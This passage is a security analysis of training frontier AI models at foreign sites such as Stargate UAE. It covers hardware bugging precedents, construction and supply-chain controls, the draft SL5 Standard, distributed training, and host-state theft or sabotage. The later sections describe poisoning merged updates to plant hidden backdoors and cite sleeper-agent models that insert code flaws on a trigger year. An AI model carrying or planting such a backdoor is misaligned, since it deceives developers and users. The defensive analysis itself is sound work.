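A more serious risk is a hidden cable that could carry data out of the site. A developer can monitor the cables it knows about and limit their speed, but a fibre laid under the floor before the hall opened would avoid both controls. The fibre would carry nothing until someone connected it to a machine that held readable data, so the host would need help from a builder during construction and from an installer or technician later.

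Builders could also put sensors on the power supply, which would show when a training run started, stopped or failed, and roughly how large it was. This information would interest an intelligence service, but it would not give the service a model it could run.

### The typewriters of Project GUNMAN

The second precedent from Moscow involved equipment. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), a history published by the NSA, the agency learned in August 1983 that an American ally had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. The agency assumed that the KGB would do at least as much against the United States. In February 1984 President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a secret plan to replace the communications and office equipment at the American embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines in the United States.

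In May 1984 the NSA shipped about ten tons of new equipment to Moscow, and its staff brought back eleven tons of old equipment. Around 25 people then searched the old equipment, x-raying each item and comparing the image with one of an unaltered machine. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He x-rayed the whole machine and found a row of circuits inside a metal bar.

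Six of the 44 typewriters in that shipment had bugs. Inspectors then found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate, for a total of 16. The oldest had been in use since about October 1976.

A Selectric prints with a ball that turns to a different position for each letter. Soviet technicians had replaced the metal arms that controlled the ball with arms that had magnets in their tips. Sensors in the bar detected how the arms moved and turned each character into four bits. After storing eight characters, the bug sent them by radio to a nearby listening post. The Soviets could therefore read a document as a secretary typed it, before anyone encrypted it.

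An American technician inspected the embassy's typewriters in 1978 and missed the bugs. He x-rayed only the motor and its power supply, but the bugs of that time ran on batteries. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off when inspectors were around, and they hid the signals among their television broadcasts.

Soviet intelligence officers most likely fitted the bugs while customs officials had the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do it in half an hour. According to a retired security officer in The Foreign Service Journal (2024), the KGB could not control which offices the typewriters went to, so it bugged as many as it could. The FBI tried to trace which offices had used them, but the State Department destroyed its records every two years.

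There is no published figure for the total cost of the repair. Congress appropriated $35 million to improve embassy security, in the 1985 budget according to the Senate committee and in 1986 according to Maneki, but that money also covered American missions in other countries. The embassy needed 250 replacement typewriters, but the NSA could find only 50, so it gave them to the most sensitive offices.

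### Chips in transit

Chips for a Gulf site travel by air freight from the factory, then pass through customs, a warehouse and the installers. They hold no model weights in transit, so a thief would get only hardware. But a customs officer left alone with a server for half an hour could add a part that would help someone reach its data later. The part could go in a power supply, a network card or the controller that lets administrators manage the server remotely.

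Such a part would still have to send out what it collected. A typewriter bug could send no more than someone typed. At ten characters a second, which is faster than most people type, that comes to 40 bits a second. Sending the 2 terabytes of weights from the trillion-parameter model in the first section would take

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 40 bits per second = 400,000,000,000 seconds,

or almost 13,000 years. A modern implant would be much faster, but even at a million bits a second the transfer would take about six months. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about six seconds at the speed of the typewriter bug. A hidden transmitter is therefore much more useful for stealing keys and passwords than for stealing a model, unless it can connect to a fast cable.

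The NSA's shipment to Moscow shows how to protect equipment shipped to a hostile country. Before the equipment left, staff x-rayed each item and took it apart so that they could check it again when it came back. They coated components with a material that would reveal tampering, sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy, and closed the crates with staples that carried microscopic marks. Light sensors in the trailers recorded each time someone opened a door. The NSA found no sign that the Soviets had touched any of the equipment.

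But the crates travelled as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. A company's servers have no such protection, so customs officers in Abu Dhabi can open their crates. Seals would show the developer that a crate had been opened, but customs inspections are routine, so this would not reveal the officers' motives. The problem is worse if G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI thinks likely, because G42 might then receive the servers before OpenAI's staff see them.

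Installers connect the thousands of cables that will carry gradients and weights between racks, though they usually finish before any data arrives. Many clusters do not encrypt this traffic, so a tap on the right cables could later collect large parts of a model in readable form. The tap would need a separate route to send the data out of the building, such as a fibre that a builder had left there.

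### Guards, cleaners and technicians

After the site opens, a smaller group of people comes and goes every day. The table lists what each of them could do alone.

| Person | What they could plant, copy or remove | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Let someone in, turn off a camera, report who is on shift | A login to the machines |
| Cleaner | Leave a small device, photograph screens and labels, take discarded parts | Time alone with an open machine |
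| Cooling technician | Hide a device in the pipework or control cabinets, stop the cooling | Any view of the data |
| Electrical technician | Measure the site's power use, cut the power | Any view of the data |
| Chip repair technician | Take out drives and boards, fit altered parts, plug in a laptop | Encryption keys, if the developer keeps them elsewhere |

Repair technicians have the most useful access because opening machines is their job. A chip's fast memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a failed chip contains no weights when it leaves the building. A solid-state drive keeps its contents without power, and one drive can hold a full checkpoint. Encrypting the drives makes a stolen one useless unless the thief also has the key. A technician could also attack a processor while it is running, which is a problem for encrypted computing.

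Cooling and electrical technicians are hard to keep out of a training site. Nvidia's GB300 racks are cooled with liquid, and pipes connect each rack to equipment elsewhere on the site. At Stargate UAE, Khazna is developing the buildings that house this equipment and Abu Dhabi's utilities supply the power, so many of the people who maintain these systems will work for companies in the host country.

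The Moscow embassy also relied on local staff. In June 1985 an FBI expert told the Senate committee that the embassy's more than 200 Soviet employees gave the KGB opportunities for espionage. A host state can also pressure workers it hasn't recruited in advance. The UAE, for example, can detain workers or deport foreign ones, so even a loyal technician may find it hard to refuse a request from State Security.

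Guards can fail too, even when they are citizens of the developer's own country. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who had guarded the Moscow embassy, admitted that he had helped the KGB obtain classified material, and a court-martial convicted him of espionage in 1987. Investigators feared that marines had let Soviet agents into the most sensitive rooms for hours at a time. Prosecutors later dropped that accusation, but the committee's criticism of the building still applied, because the alarm system depended on a single marine at the main guard post.

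### How the US government builds secret rooms abroad

The United States has a standard procedure for building secure rooms in countries it doesn't trust. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which came into force in 2010, governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. *ICS 705-1*, a companion document from the same year by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires each project to have a site security manager who is responsible for security throughout construction.

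The standard relies mainly on builders with security clearances. A project abroad that uses builders without them must have construction surveillance technicians to watch the work. According to IDS International's *Construction Surveillance Technician (CST)*, a job advertisement for State Department projects, the technicians inspect materials before installation, control who enters the site and escort workers near the secure areas. Projects can also use cleared American guards, who are US citizens with Top Secret clearance.

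Military engineers still treat these measures as necessary on friendly territory. *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a Society of American Military Engineers (SAME) conference session on secure facilities in the US military's European area, listed site security, construction surveillance, cleared workers, screened materials and secure shipping among the requirements, along with host-nation rules.

Construction security rules work only if someone enforces them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* (1989) blamed the bugging of the new US embassy building in Moscow on the State Department's inadequate oversight of the Soviet contractors.

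### The draft SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts ICD 705 to AI companies. The March 2026 draft is a proposal written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its main sections cover only the measures that take years to prepare.

Any machine that can reach protected models must sit in a "Red Zone", an area whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Each entrance has two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorised person in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside. Shielding and separate power equipment limit the faint electrical and radio signals through which computers can leak information. Systems that handle weights also need shielded racks, which would cut a radio signal to about one ten-billionth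 of its power, so a device like the typewriter bug would have difficulty transmitting through them.

Only staff at the highest of five trust levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians from the chip supplier, needs a continuous escort, and the company must log what they do. This would make it much harder for a cleaner or technician to act alone, but an escort has to understand a repair well enough to notice when something is wrong.

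The company would vet its own staff, using a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the highest levels it would also interview the person and their references. It would rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months, most often for the most trusted. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against a powerful state and that companies may need the government's help. They also haven't settled how to vet people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices, as a developer in Abu Dhabi would have to do.

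For hardware, the draft requires companies to keep a list of suppliers and pass the security requirements on to subcontractors. Before accepting AI chips, companies would test the security features on a sample of them. They would inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as x-rays and electrical tests. Chips should run only firmware (their built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. This would block many changes made in transit, but not every added circuit.

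The draft lets the company's own security chief or site security manager certify that a building meets the standard, but questions whether this would provide as much assurance as a government inspection. The doubt is greater at a rented site, where the security chief would be certifying a structure that the landlord had built, possibly before the developer's staff could watch the work. Another unresolved question is how to isolate a Red Zone from shared power, cooling and fire-suppression systems.

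### Applying the rules to 100,000 chips

At 72 chips a rack, 100,000 GB300 chips would fill about 1,390 racks and use close to 200 MW, about as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE. The defences are harder to apply at this size, though some scale much better than others.

Construction is the hardest stage to control. Stargate UAE had more than 5,000 workers on site in late 2025. A developer would need 1,500 watchers at the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, 30 for every 100 workers. It would need only 125 to 250 at the ratio the Americans used in Moscow, but that ratio failed. A developer could use fewer watchers by guarding only the data halls and the places where cables and pipes enter them. It would still have to inspect the concrete and steel, because builders could hide devices in them before they reach the site.

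American builders with security clearances would reduce the need for surveillance, but a private company cannot grant those clearances itself. The company would also need the host state's permission to bring in foreign workers. The United States could use American builders for its entire Moscow embassy project only after Russia signed a new agreement in June 1992.

Secure construction is also slow. Rebuilding the Moscow embassy took more than three years, from January 1997 to May 2000. At Stargate UAE, the first two halls were due to open about 18 months after builders started clearing the land. The structure is almost finished, so it is too late to supervise the foundation pour. A developer that didn't watch the work would have to rely on scanning, which failed to clear the Moscow building, or build a new enclosure inside the hall.

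Hardware inspection would be easier to organise, but sampling is a poor way to find a small number of altered machines. If a developer inspects a share s of its racks at random and the host has altered k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A developer that inspects 5 per cent of the racks has a 5 per cent chance of finding a single altered rack, and a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one if ten are altered. The KGB bugged 13 typewriters at an embassy that needed about 250, so inspecting 5 per cent of them would have given an almost even chance of finding a bugged one. A host attacking an AI cluster may need to alter fewer machines, because many groups of racks hold a complete copy of the model. The developer would have to inspect nearly all the racks to have a good chance of finding a single altered one.

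That means inspecting well over 1,300 tonnes of equipment, compared with the eleven tons that the NSA brought home from Moscow. The NSA had to examine many different kinds of machine, but a developer's racks are nearly identical, so software could compare each x-ray with a reference image from the factory. The developer could do this before shipping, seal the crates as the NSA did and send its own staff with them. It would then only need to check the seals and any suspicious machines in Abu Dhabi.

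The two-person rule for repairs also looks manageable. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced about 78 per cent of them to hardware. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 37 hardware faults a day. If each fault required two trusted people for two hours, repairs would take about 150 person-hours a day, or 19 eight-hour shifts. Maintaining the cooling and power systems would take more, but a large AI company could afford the staff.

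Finding enough people who can pass the vetting and are willing to live in the Gulf may be harder than paying them. The host's intelligence service would also have the most reason to approach these people. ICD 705 requires a response to an alarm within five minutes when secret material is stored in the open, as weights in a running cluster would be. The developer would need its own guards on site to meet that limit, because the nearest police would answer to the host state.

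### The "vault within a vault"

In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company's agreement with G42 could lead to a second phase in which it exported model weights, The Japan Times reported. He gave no firm date. Smith also described a possible "vault within a vault", which would reduce the area Microsoft had to protect by putting the AI chips and model weights in a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted access.

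The rebuilt US embassy in Moscow has secure floors on top of a structure that the United States doesn't trust. An inner vault in a data centre would similarly keep most of the landlord's employees away from the chips. Microsoft could build the vault with its own contractors even if Khazna had built everything around it. Pipes and power cables would have to pass through the vault's wall, and the host state could still stop the cooling or force its way in.

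A vault suits inference better than training. A developer could serve a model from a limited number of racks in one guarded room. In a large training run, almost every rack handles the weights, so the vault would have to be as big as the data hall and hold about 1,390 racks. The draft SL5 Standard has the same problem because it requires all systems that handle weights to stay inside its protected areas.

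There is no public evidence that Microsoft has built the vault. The company already offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its chips in the UAE, so weights worth protecting are probably in the country. The security duties in Microsoft's agreement with G42 may cover how the weights are stored. The official announcements about Stargate UAE name the companies that build and run the halls, but they do not describe any security zones inside the halls or specify which of those companies' employees may enter the rooms with the chips.

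## Splitting one training run across countries

A developer that cannot wall off a whole training hall abroad could do less of the training there. It could give the foreign site a full copy of the model and some of the data, or only some of the model's layers. It could also do all the training at home and use the foreign site only to produce practice examples. The choice largely determines how much a host state could steal and how much network capacity the site needs.

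Suppose the earlier trillion-parameter model, with 2 TB of weights, completes a training step every five seconds.

### A full copy at every site, updated at every step

The usual way to train on several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the weights and processes its own share of each batch. The sites then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. A host state that can read the machines at any one site can copy the whole model.

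Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical training run split across 23 American sites along 4,800 km of fibre. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so it would cross the network in 24 milliseconds, a short delay compared with a training step of about five seconds.

Bandwidth is a bigger problem. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange of gradients. Neighbouring sites would need a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI put the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centres, but it assumed new fibre along American highways.

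A trillion-parameter model needs much less bandwidth. Each site would send about 16 trillion bits per step, which takes 80 terabits per second (Tb/s) if the exchange must finish in a fifth of a second. If the sites could spread the exchange over the whole five-second step, 3.2 Tb/s would be enough. A cable route of 15,000 km, roughly the distance from the eastern United States to Abu Dhabi, would add 75 milliseconds each way, so distance alone would not rule out synchronous training with a Gulf site.

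The longest tests by large companies cover much shorter distances. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across sites with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds and kept more than 96 per cent of the single-site speed. Since Llama 4, Meta has run training jobs on about 100,000 chips in several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). Each chip stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest as needed, so both weights and gradients cross the cables between buildings.

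Li and colleagues also simulated longer delays and found that a one-millisecond delay sharply slowed training in a layout with 62 exchanges per step around rings of 1,024 chips. A developer using a Gulf site would have to rearrange the work so that only a few machines at each end exchanged data across the border, and only rarely.

### Full copies that merge less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, cuts the traffic by letting the sites drift apart for a while. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. Each of M sites starts from the same weights, θ, and trains alone for H steps on its own data. Site m ends with slightly different weights, θₘ. The sites then average their changes:

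Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site loads the updated θ and starts again. Because the sites exchange data once every H steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of H.

Researchers have run DiLoCo with as many as 500 steps between merges and lost little quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At five seconds a step, the sites would merge once every 42 minutes. Sending 2 TB in that time takes 6.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and shrinking each number in the update to four bits reduces this to 1.6 Gb/s. But going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the computing power by a third.

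*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes the most advanced published version. It divides the weights into 24 pieces and merges one piece at each step through a central program called the syncer. The syncer doesn't wait for every site, so a broken one cannot stall the others. According to Google DeepMind's summary, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), this method needed 0.84 Gb/s in a simulation with eight data centres, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s.

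That model is about 80 times smaller than the trillion-parameter example. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a related method for models above 100 billion parameters, but the evidence on quality is thin even for small models. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that earlier work had hardly tested how such models perform after fine-tuning. Douillard and colleagues report that the model in that study did worse than a conventionally trained one. After fine-tuning, their own 5-billion-parameter model scored about three points lower than a conventional one on a knowledge test and about 12 points higher on a mathematics test.

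DiLoCo makes it practical to train one model across several countries, but it doesn't keep the weights from the host states, because each site still holds a full copy. It also adds a risk of interception on the cables between sites. In Google's version, the sites send each other pieces of the weights, so anyone who could read the traffic for 24 steps, or two minutes, would have a complete model.

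### Only some of the layers

A model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. A developer can put the first layers at one site and the rest at another. Each site then holds only its own part of the weights and the matching optimizer state. The first site sends its intermediate results for each token (a word or part of one) over the cable, and the second sends back corrections to them.

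The traffic depends on how much text the model reads per step. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, trained on up to 63 million tokens at a time. If each token's results consist of 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, a step sends

63,000,000 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = about 2 TB

in each direction, or 3.2 Tb/s at five seconds a step. That happens to match the figure for exchanging gradients. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, has compressed these results up to 100-fold, though only on a model of about 8 billion parameters.

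Whether splitting a model by layers is faster than splitting the data depends on the type of model. Li and colleagues tested both approaches with links between clusters at a sixteenth of full bandwidth. For a conventional 17-billion-parameter model, splitting the data was about 28 per cent faster. For a model with 128 "experts" (sub-networks of which only a few process each token), splitting the layers was 49 per cent faster, because adding experts increases the amount of gradient data but not the amount of data passed between layers. Many of the largest models now use experts, which favours splitting by layers, the design that leaves less of the model on foreign soil.

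A host that copied half the layers would have a model that doesn't work. It would have to train replacements for the missing layers, and how much work that takes probably depends on how many are missing. The share of layers abroad roughly matches the share of computing done there, because each site has to finish its layers in the same time. A developer that did a tenth of the run's computing in Abu Dhabi would leave about a tenth of the model there.

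Hosts could also pool their parts, or one host could collect different layers over time if the developer moved them around. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a defence that, at intervals, applies a random mathematical transformation to the end of one part and the reverse transformation to the start of the next. The two cancel out while the model runs, but parts copied in different intervals no longer fit together. According to the paper's analysis, making them fit would take about as much computing as training the model from scratch. Parts copied in the same interval would still fit, so the method offers less protection against two governments that coordinate their theft.

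### Producing practice data abroad

After the main training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training system makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, and a foreign site can do it while only a site at home updates the weights.

The machines that generate attempts don't need the latest weights. They often use a version two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI's 2025 review. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 machines, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the training.

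The foreign site still needs all the weights to generate anything, but it doesn't need the optimizer state, and it sends back only text and a little data about it. If the developer sent new weights every half hour and the site returned a billion tokens in that time, at four bytes each, the site would receive about 9 Gb/s but send only about 18 megabits per second (Mb/s). The developer could therefore cap outgoing traffic at a low rate, which would stop the site from exporting a model quickly over the network.

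The table compares the designs for the trillion-parameter example. The bandwidth figures are calculated from the assumptions above. Nobody has demonstrated these designs at this scale between continents.

| Design | What the foreign site holds | Traffic across the border | Effect of a 150-millisecond round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies, updated at every step | All the weights, with optimizer state | 3.2 to 80 Tb/s each way | About 3 per cent of each step, in a suitable layout |
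| DiLoCo, merging every 500 steps | All the weights, with optimizer state | 1.6 to 6.4 Gb/s each way | Negligible |
| Layers divided between sites | Some layers, with their optimizer state | 3.2 Tb/s each way before compression | Each group of data waits, so the sites must work on others meanwhile |
| Reinforcement-learning data only | All the weights, no optimizer state | About 9 Gb/s in, 18 Mb/s out | Negligible |

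### Encrypting the link

All of these designs send valuable data over cables that pass through other countries. Encryption protects this data well against cable taps. A device at the edge of each site encrypts everything that leaves, so a spy tapping the cable can't read it. A device at the receiving site decrypts the data and rejects any message that the spy has altered.

The draft SL5 Standard requires traffic between facilities to pass through two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues also want the devices to meet level 3 of the US government's standard for encryption hardware, which includes protection against physical tampering.

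But the device in Abu Dhabi decrypts the traffic inside a building that the host can enter. An officer who connects a laptop to the cable on the inner side could read the traffic without breaking any encryption. The draft proposes keeping the data encrypted until it reaches the AI chip and encrypting it again before it leaves. The chip still has to work on readable data, so security would then depend on whether the chip can withstand an attacker who has physical possession of it, which is the problem that encrypted computing faces.

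### What the host can do through its carriers

Even with perfect encryption, a host that licenses the carriers and the stations where undersea cables come ashore could interfere with a run. Through its telecoms regulator, the host could order a carrier to:

- **Record the traffic.** The recording would be worthless without the keys, unless the host later obtained them. Modern encryption systems regularly create new keys and delete the old ones, which limits what a stolen key can open.
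- **Measure it.** Regular exchanges of 2 TB would suggest a model of around a trillion parameters, and the gaps between them would show how fast it trained. Sending dummy data at a constant rate would hide this, but the developer would have to pay for the extra bandwidth.
- **Delay it or drop some of it.** This would slow the run and could look like an ordinary bad line.
- **Cut it.** The foreign site would then have to stop or train alone.

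A carrier could greatly slow a link between training sites by dropping very little data. The fast networks that link AI chips often use Go-Back-N, a method that resends the lost packet and everything sent after it. On a 400 Gb/s link with a 150-millisecond round trip, about 7.5 gigabytes are in transit, or 1.8 million packets of 4 kilobytes. If the carrier dropped one packet in two million, the link's useful speed would fall by roughly half. Li and colleagues cite loss rates of 0.1 to 10 per cent for networks between distant sites, so the developer would have trouble proving sabotage. The developer could make this attack far less effective by using a method that resends only the missing packets.

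The damage from a delay or a cut depends on the design of the run. If the sites share updates at every step, the run stops until the developer reorganises it without the missing site. DiLoCo-style methods can cope with sites leaving and rejoining, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that ignoring a failed merge risks making such a run unstable, because merging keeps the sites' copies of the model from drifting apart. Google's version leaves the absent site out of the merge and has it catch up when it returns.

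A multi-country run also exposes traffic between sites to states that host none of them. For instance, most cables from the Gulf to Europe cross Egypt, where the authorities could record the traffic or cut the cables.

### Bandwidth limits and the draft SL5 Standard

A cap on outgoing traffic slows the theft of a model, but it also slows the updates a site has to send during training. The table shows both effects at three speeds. The last column gives the number of five-second training steps a site would have to run alone before it could send one complete update, compressed to four bits per number.

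| Outgoing speed | Time to send 2 TB of weights | Steps between merges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 160 seconds | 8 |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 800 |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 80,000 |

At 1 Gb/s a DiLoCo run might barely be workable, since 800 steps between updates is not far beyond the 500 that researchers have tried. At 10 Mb/s it is unworkable. A thief who compresses the weights to four bits can send out the whole model in the same time it takes to send one update. If each site has to send out changes to every weight, no bandwidth limit can allow the updates and still prevent the theft.

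The draft SL5 Standard restricts distributed training for the sake of security. It requires each weight enclave, the isolated network where systems that handle protected weights must stay, to be in one physical facility. A company may have several enclaves, but no network link may connect them directly. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the limit holds even if an attacker takes over the software.

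The draft leaves the limit to the company. For the theft of 2 TB to take a year, the limit would have to be about 0.5 Mb/s. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit is workable only if the model is much bigger than the data that legitimately has to leave. The updates in a DiLoCo run could not meet that condition, but text from a foreign inference or reinforcement-learning site could if the company kept the volume down.

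Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft gives an example, which it labels speculative, of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day by courier. A courier can easily carry 2 TB a day, which averages 185 Mb/s. But at five seconds a step, the sites would train separately for 17,280 steps between exchanges, about 35 times the longest DiLoCo interval that Epoch AI describes. Reinforcement learning may suit couriers better if each update takes minutes or hours. The drives would still have to pass through the host's customs, where officials could delay them.

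Thiergart and colleagues call distributed training an open question because they are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. If nobody can, they expect the rule on physical drives to severely constrain or prevent such training. Under the current draft, a developer could not run any of the live full-copy designs between Texas and Abu Dhabi and claim to meet SL5.

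### Tampering through the updates

A host that controls the machines at its site could also damage or alter the model. It could have them train on data of its choosing, or change the update directly, and then send the update through the encrypted link as usual. The developer's system merges the update and passes the result to every site, so the change reaches copies that the host cannot physically access. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the update does come from the right site.

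Google's merging rule shows how a small lie could have a large effect. The syncer gives each site's update the weight

w = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps),

using figures that the sites themselves report. Suppose eight equal sites take part and one claims ten times as many tokens as it processed. Its weight rises 100-fold, and it gets 100 of every 107 parts of the merge, or 93 per cent. The developer could prevent this easily by rejecting figures that the site's chips could not have achieved. But the experiments by Douillard and colleagues simulate failing hardware, and a captured site would not behave like a broken one. It would keep working normally and send updates that looked plausible.

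Researchers have studied this problem since well before DiLoCo, mostly with small image-recognition models. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that if a system simply averages its participants' updates, a single dishonest participant can dictate the outcome. They proposed a rule called Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. Krum's guarantee holds against f dishonest participants only if there are more than 2f + 2 in total, so tolerating one dishonest site requires at least five sites. A run shared by the United States, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have three, unless the developer split its American machines into several sites.

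DiLoCo also poses a specific problem for filters of this kind. Douillard and colleagues found that honest sites' updates are almost at right angles to one another. If they are also similar in size, every update is about equally far from every other, so a rule that looks for outliers has little basis for choosing one.

Attackers can also keep their changes small. In 2019 Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that dishonest participants could get past several defences by staying within the normal variation between honest ones. Controlling a fifth of the participants, they planted hidden behaviours in image models without reducing accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a single participant could plant such a behaviour in one round by greatly enlarging its update. Limiting the size of updates makes that harder. Google's rule does so to some extent because it averages the direction and the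 size of updates separately, so an oversized update has no extra influence on the direction.

Testing the finished model may not reveal the damage if it appears only after a specific cue, because a developer that didn't know the cue would have to find it by luck. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported training models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

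Repeating part of the work is a stronger check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an inspector could re-run part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust. A developer could check its own foreign site this way by sending the training data from home and recalculating a random sample of the site's updates in the United States. Google's system already records the order of events in a run so that engineers can replay it exactly. The recalculation would have to start from the site's own saved state, and small rounding differences between chips could hide a small change.

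A 100-day run with a merge every 500 steps has about 3,460 merges. If the developer recalculated 2 per cent of the foreign site's updates, it would have an 87 per cent chance of catching a host that altered 100 updates. The chance falls to 18 per cent if the host altered ten, and to 2 per cent if it altered one. Recalculating every update would catch every alteration, but then the foreign site would add no computing power. Later training would probably weaken a change made early on, so the developer could check the last weeks of the run most closely.

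Reinforcement-learning data is easier to check. When generators use slightly old weights, the training system at home already has to run each attempt through the model again. At the same time, it could calculate how likely the older version was to produce that text, and reject text that was very unlikely. It could also score the attempts itself. The host could still generate many genuine attempts and return only those that would train the model toward the behavior it wanted, but this would influence the model much more slowly than editing its weights.

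### Runs that have crossed a border

As of November 2026, no developer had publicly said that it trained a frontier model across a national border, though several had used more than one site. OpenAI confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on multiple clusters, according to *multicluster training*, a set of technical notes. The notes also quote a paper on power use by OpenAI and others, in which the machines for one job are either in a single data centre or in several on the same electricity grid. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft has built a network of up to 400 Tb/s for training across its cloud regions, but it has not announced a frontier run that included a foreign region.

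Developers do not usually publish where they train, so a cross-border run could have happened without outsiders knowing. They have little reason to split a run across countries while they can get enough power at home. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to operate, and to spread a run over several only when one site can't supply enough power.

Smaller groups have already trained models across borders. In 2024 Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes merging their results. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the biggest models. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's weights, so it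 did not need to keep them secret from the countries hosting the machines.

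## Encrypted computing when the host can touch the machines

Even if data stayed encrypted all the way from Texas to the chips in Abu Dhabi, the chips would have to decrypt it to compute on it. In May 2024, while describing Microsoft's plans with G42, Brad Smith told Reuters there was not yet a way to encrypt model weights while a chip was using them.

Confidential computing offers a partial answer. It uses hardware features to keep data encrypted outside the processor and to shut out the machine's owner and administrators. Nvidia built a first version into the H100, its 2022 AI chip, and in September 2024 Microsoft began renting out H100 machines that used it. If it works as intended, G42 could own the servers at Stargate UAE without being able to read what OpenAI runs on them. But the chipmakers designed it for customers such as banks, which want to rent cloud servers without letting the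 cloud company's staff see their records, and not for customers whose host government can open the server.

### From power-on to the first training step

In an AI cluster, a server's central processor (CPU) runs the operating system, reads the drives and sends work to the graphics processors (GPUs), which do nearly all the arithmetic. Confidential computing has to cover both kinds of processor, because the weights pass through the CPU on their way to the GPUs.

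*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines an Intel CPU with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation ordered for Stargate UAE.

1. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, a software computer inside the real one, and encrypts its memory with a key that the server's own operating system never gets. It also takes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. The GPUs start in a confidential mode of their own.
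2. The CPU signs the fingerprint with a key that only a genuine Intel chip should be able to use, and each GPU signs a report about itself. These signed statements, which someone can check from a distance, are called attestation. The developer's computers in the United States check the signatures against certificates from Intel and Nvidia, and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they meant to run.
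3. If everything matches, the developer's key server sends the key that unlocks the stored checkpoint. The GPUs likewise release the keys for their own encrypted connections only after the checks succeed.
4. The virtual machine reads the checkpoint from the drives, decrypts it, and encrypts it again for the trip to the GPUs. The GPUs decrypt it when it arrives.
5. The GPUs train on readable numbers. When they exchange gradients over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, they encrypt the traffic.

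The table shows where someone with the right tools would find readable data once all this is working.

| Place | Data in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Solid-state drives | Encrypted, if the developer encrypts its files |
| The server's main memory | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Inside the CPU | Readable |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Readable, but the GPU blocks unauthorised requests |
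| Inside the GPU | Readable |
| NVLink | Encrypted on Blackwell and later |
| Network between racks | Readable, unless the developer adds encryption |

GPU memory is the largest gap. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a GPU reads its weights constantly and at high speed, so encrypting that memory would slow every calculation. Nvidia's design instead restricts access to the memory, which stops other software from reading the weights. Anyone who could reach the memory cells directly, however, would find the weights unencrypted.

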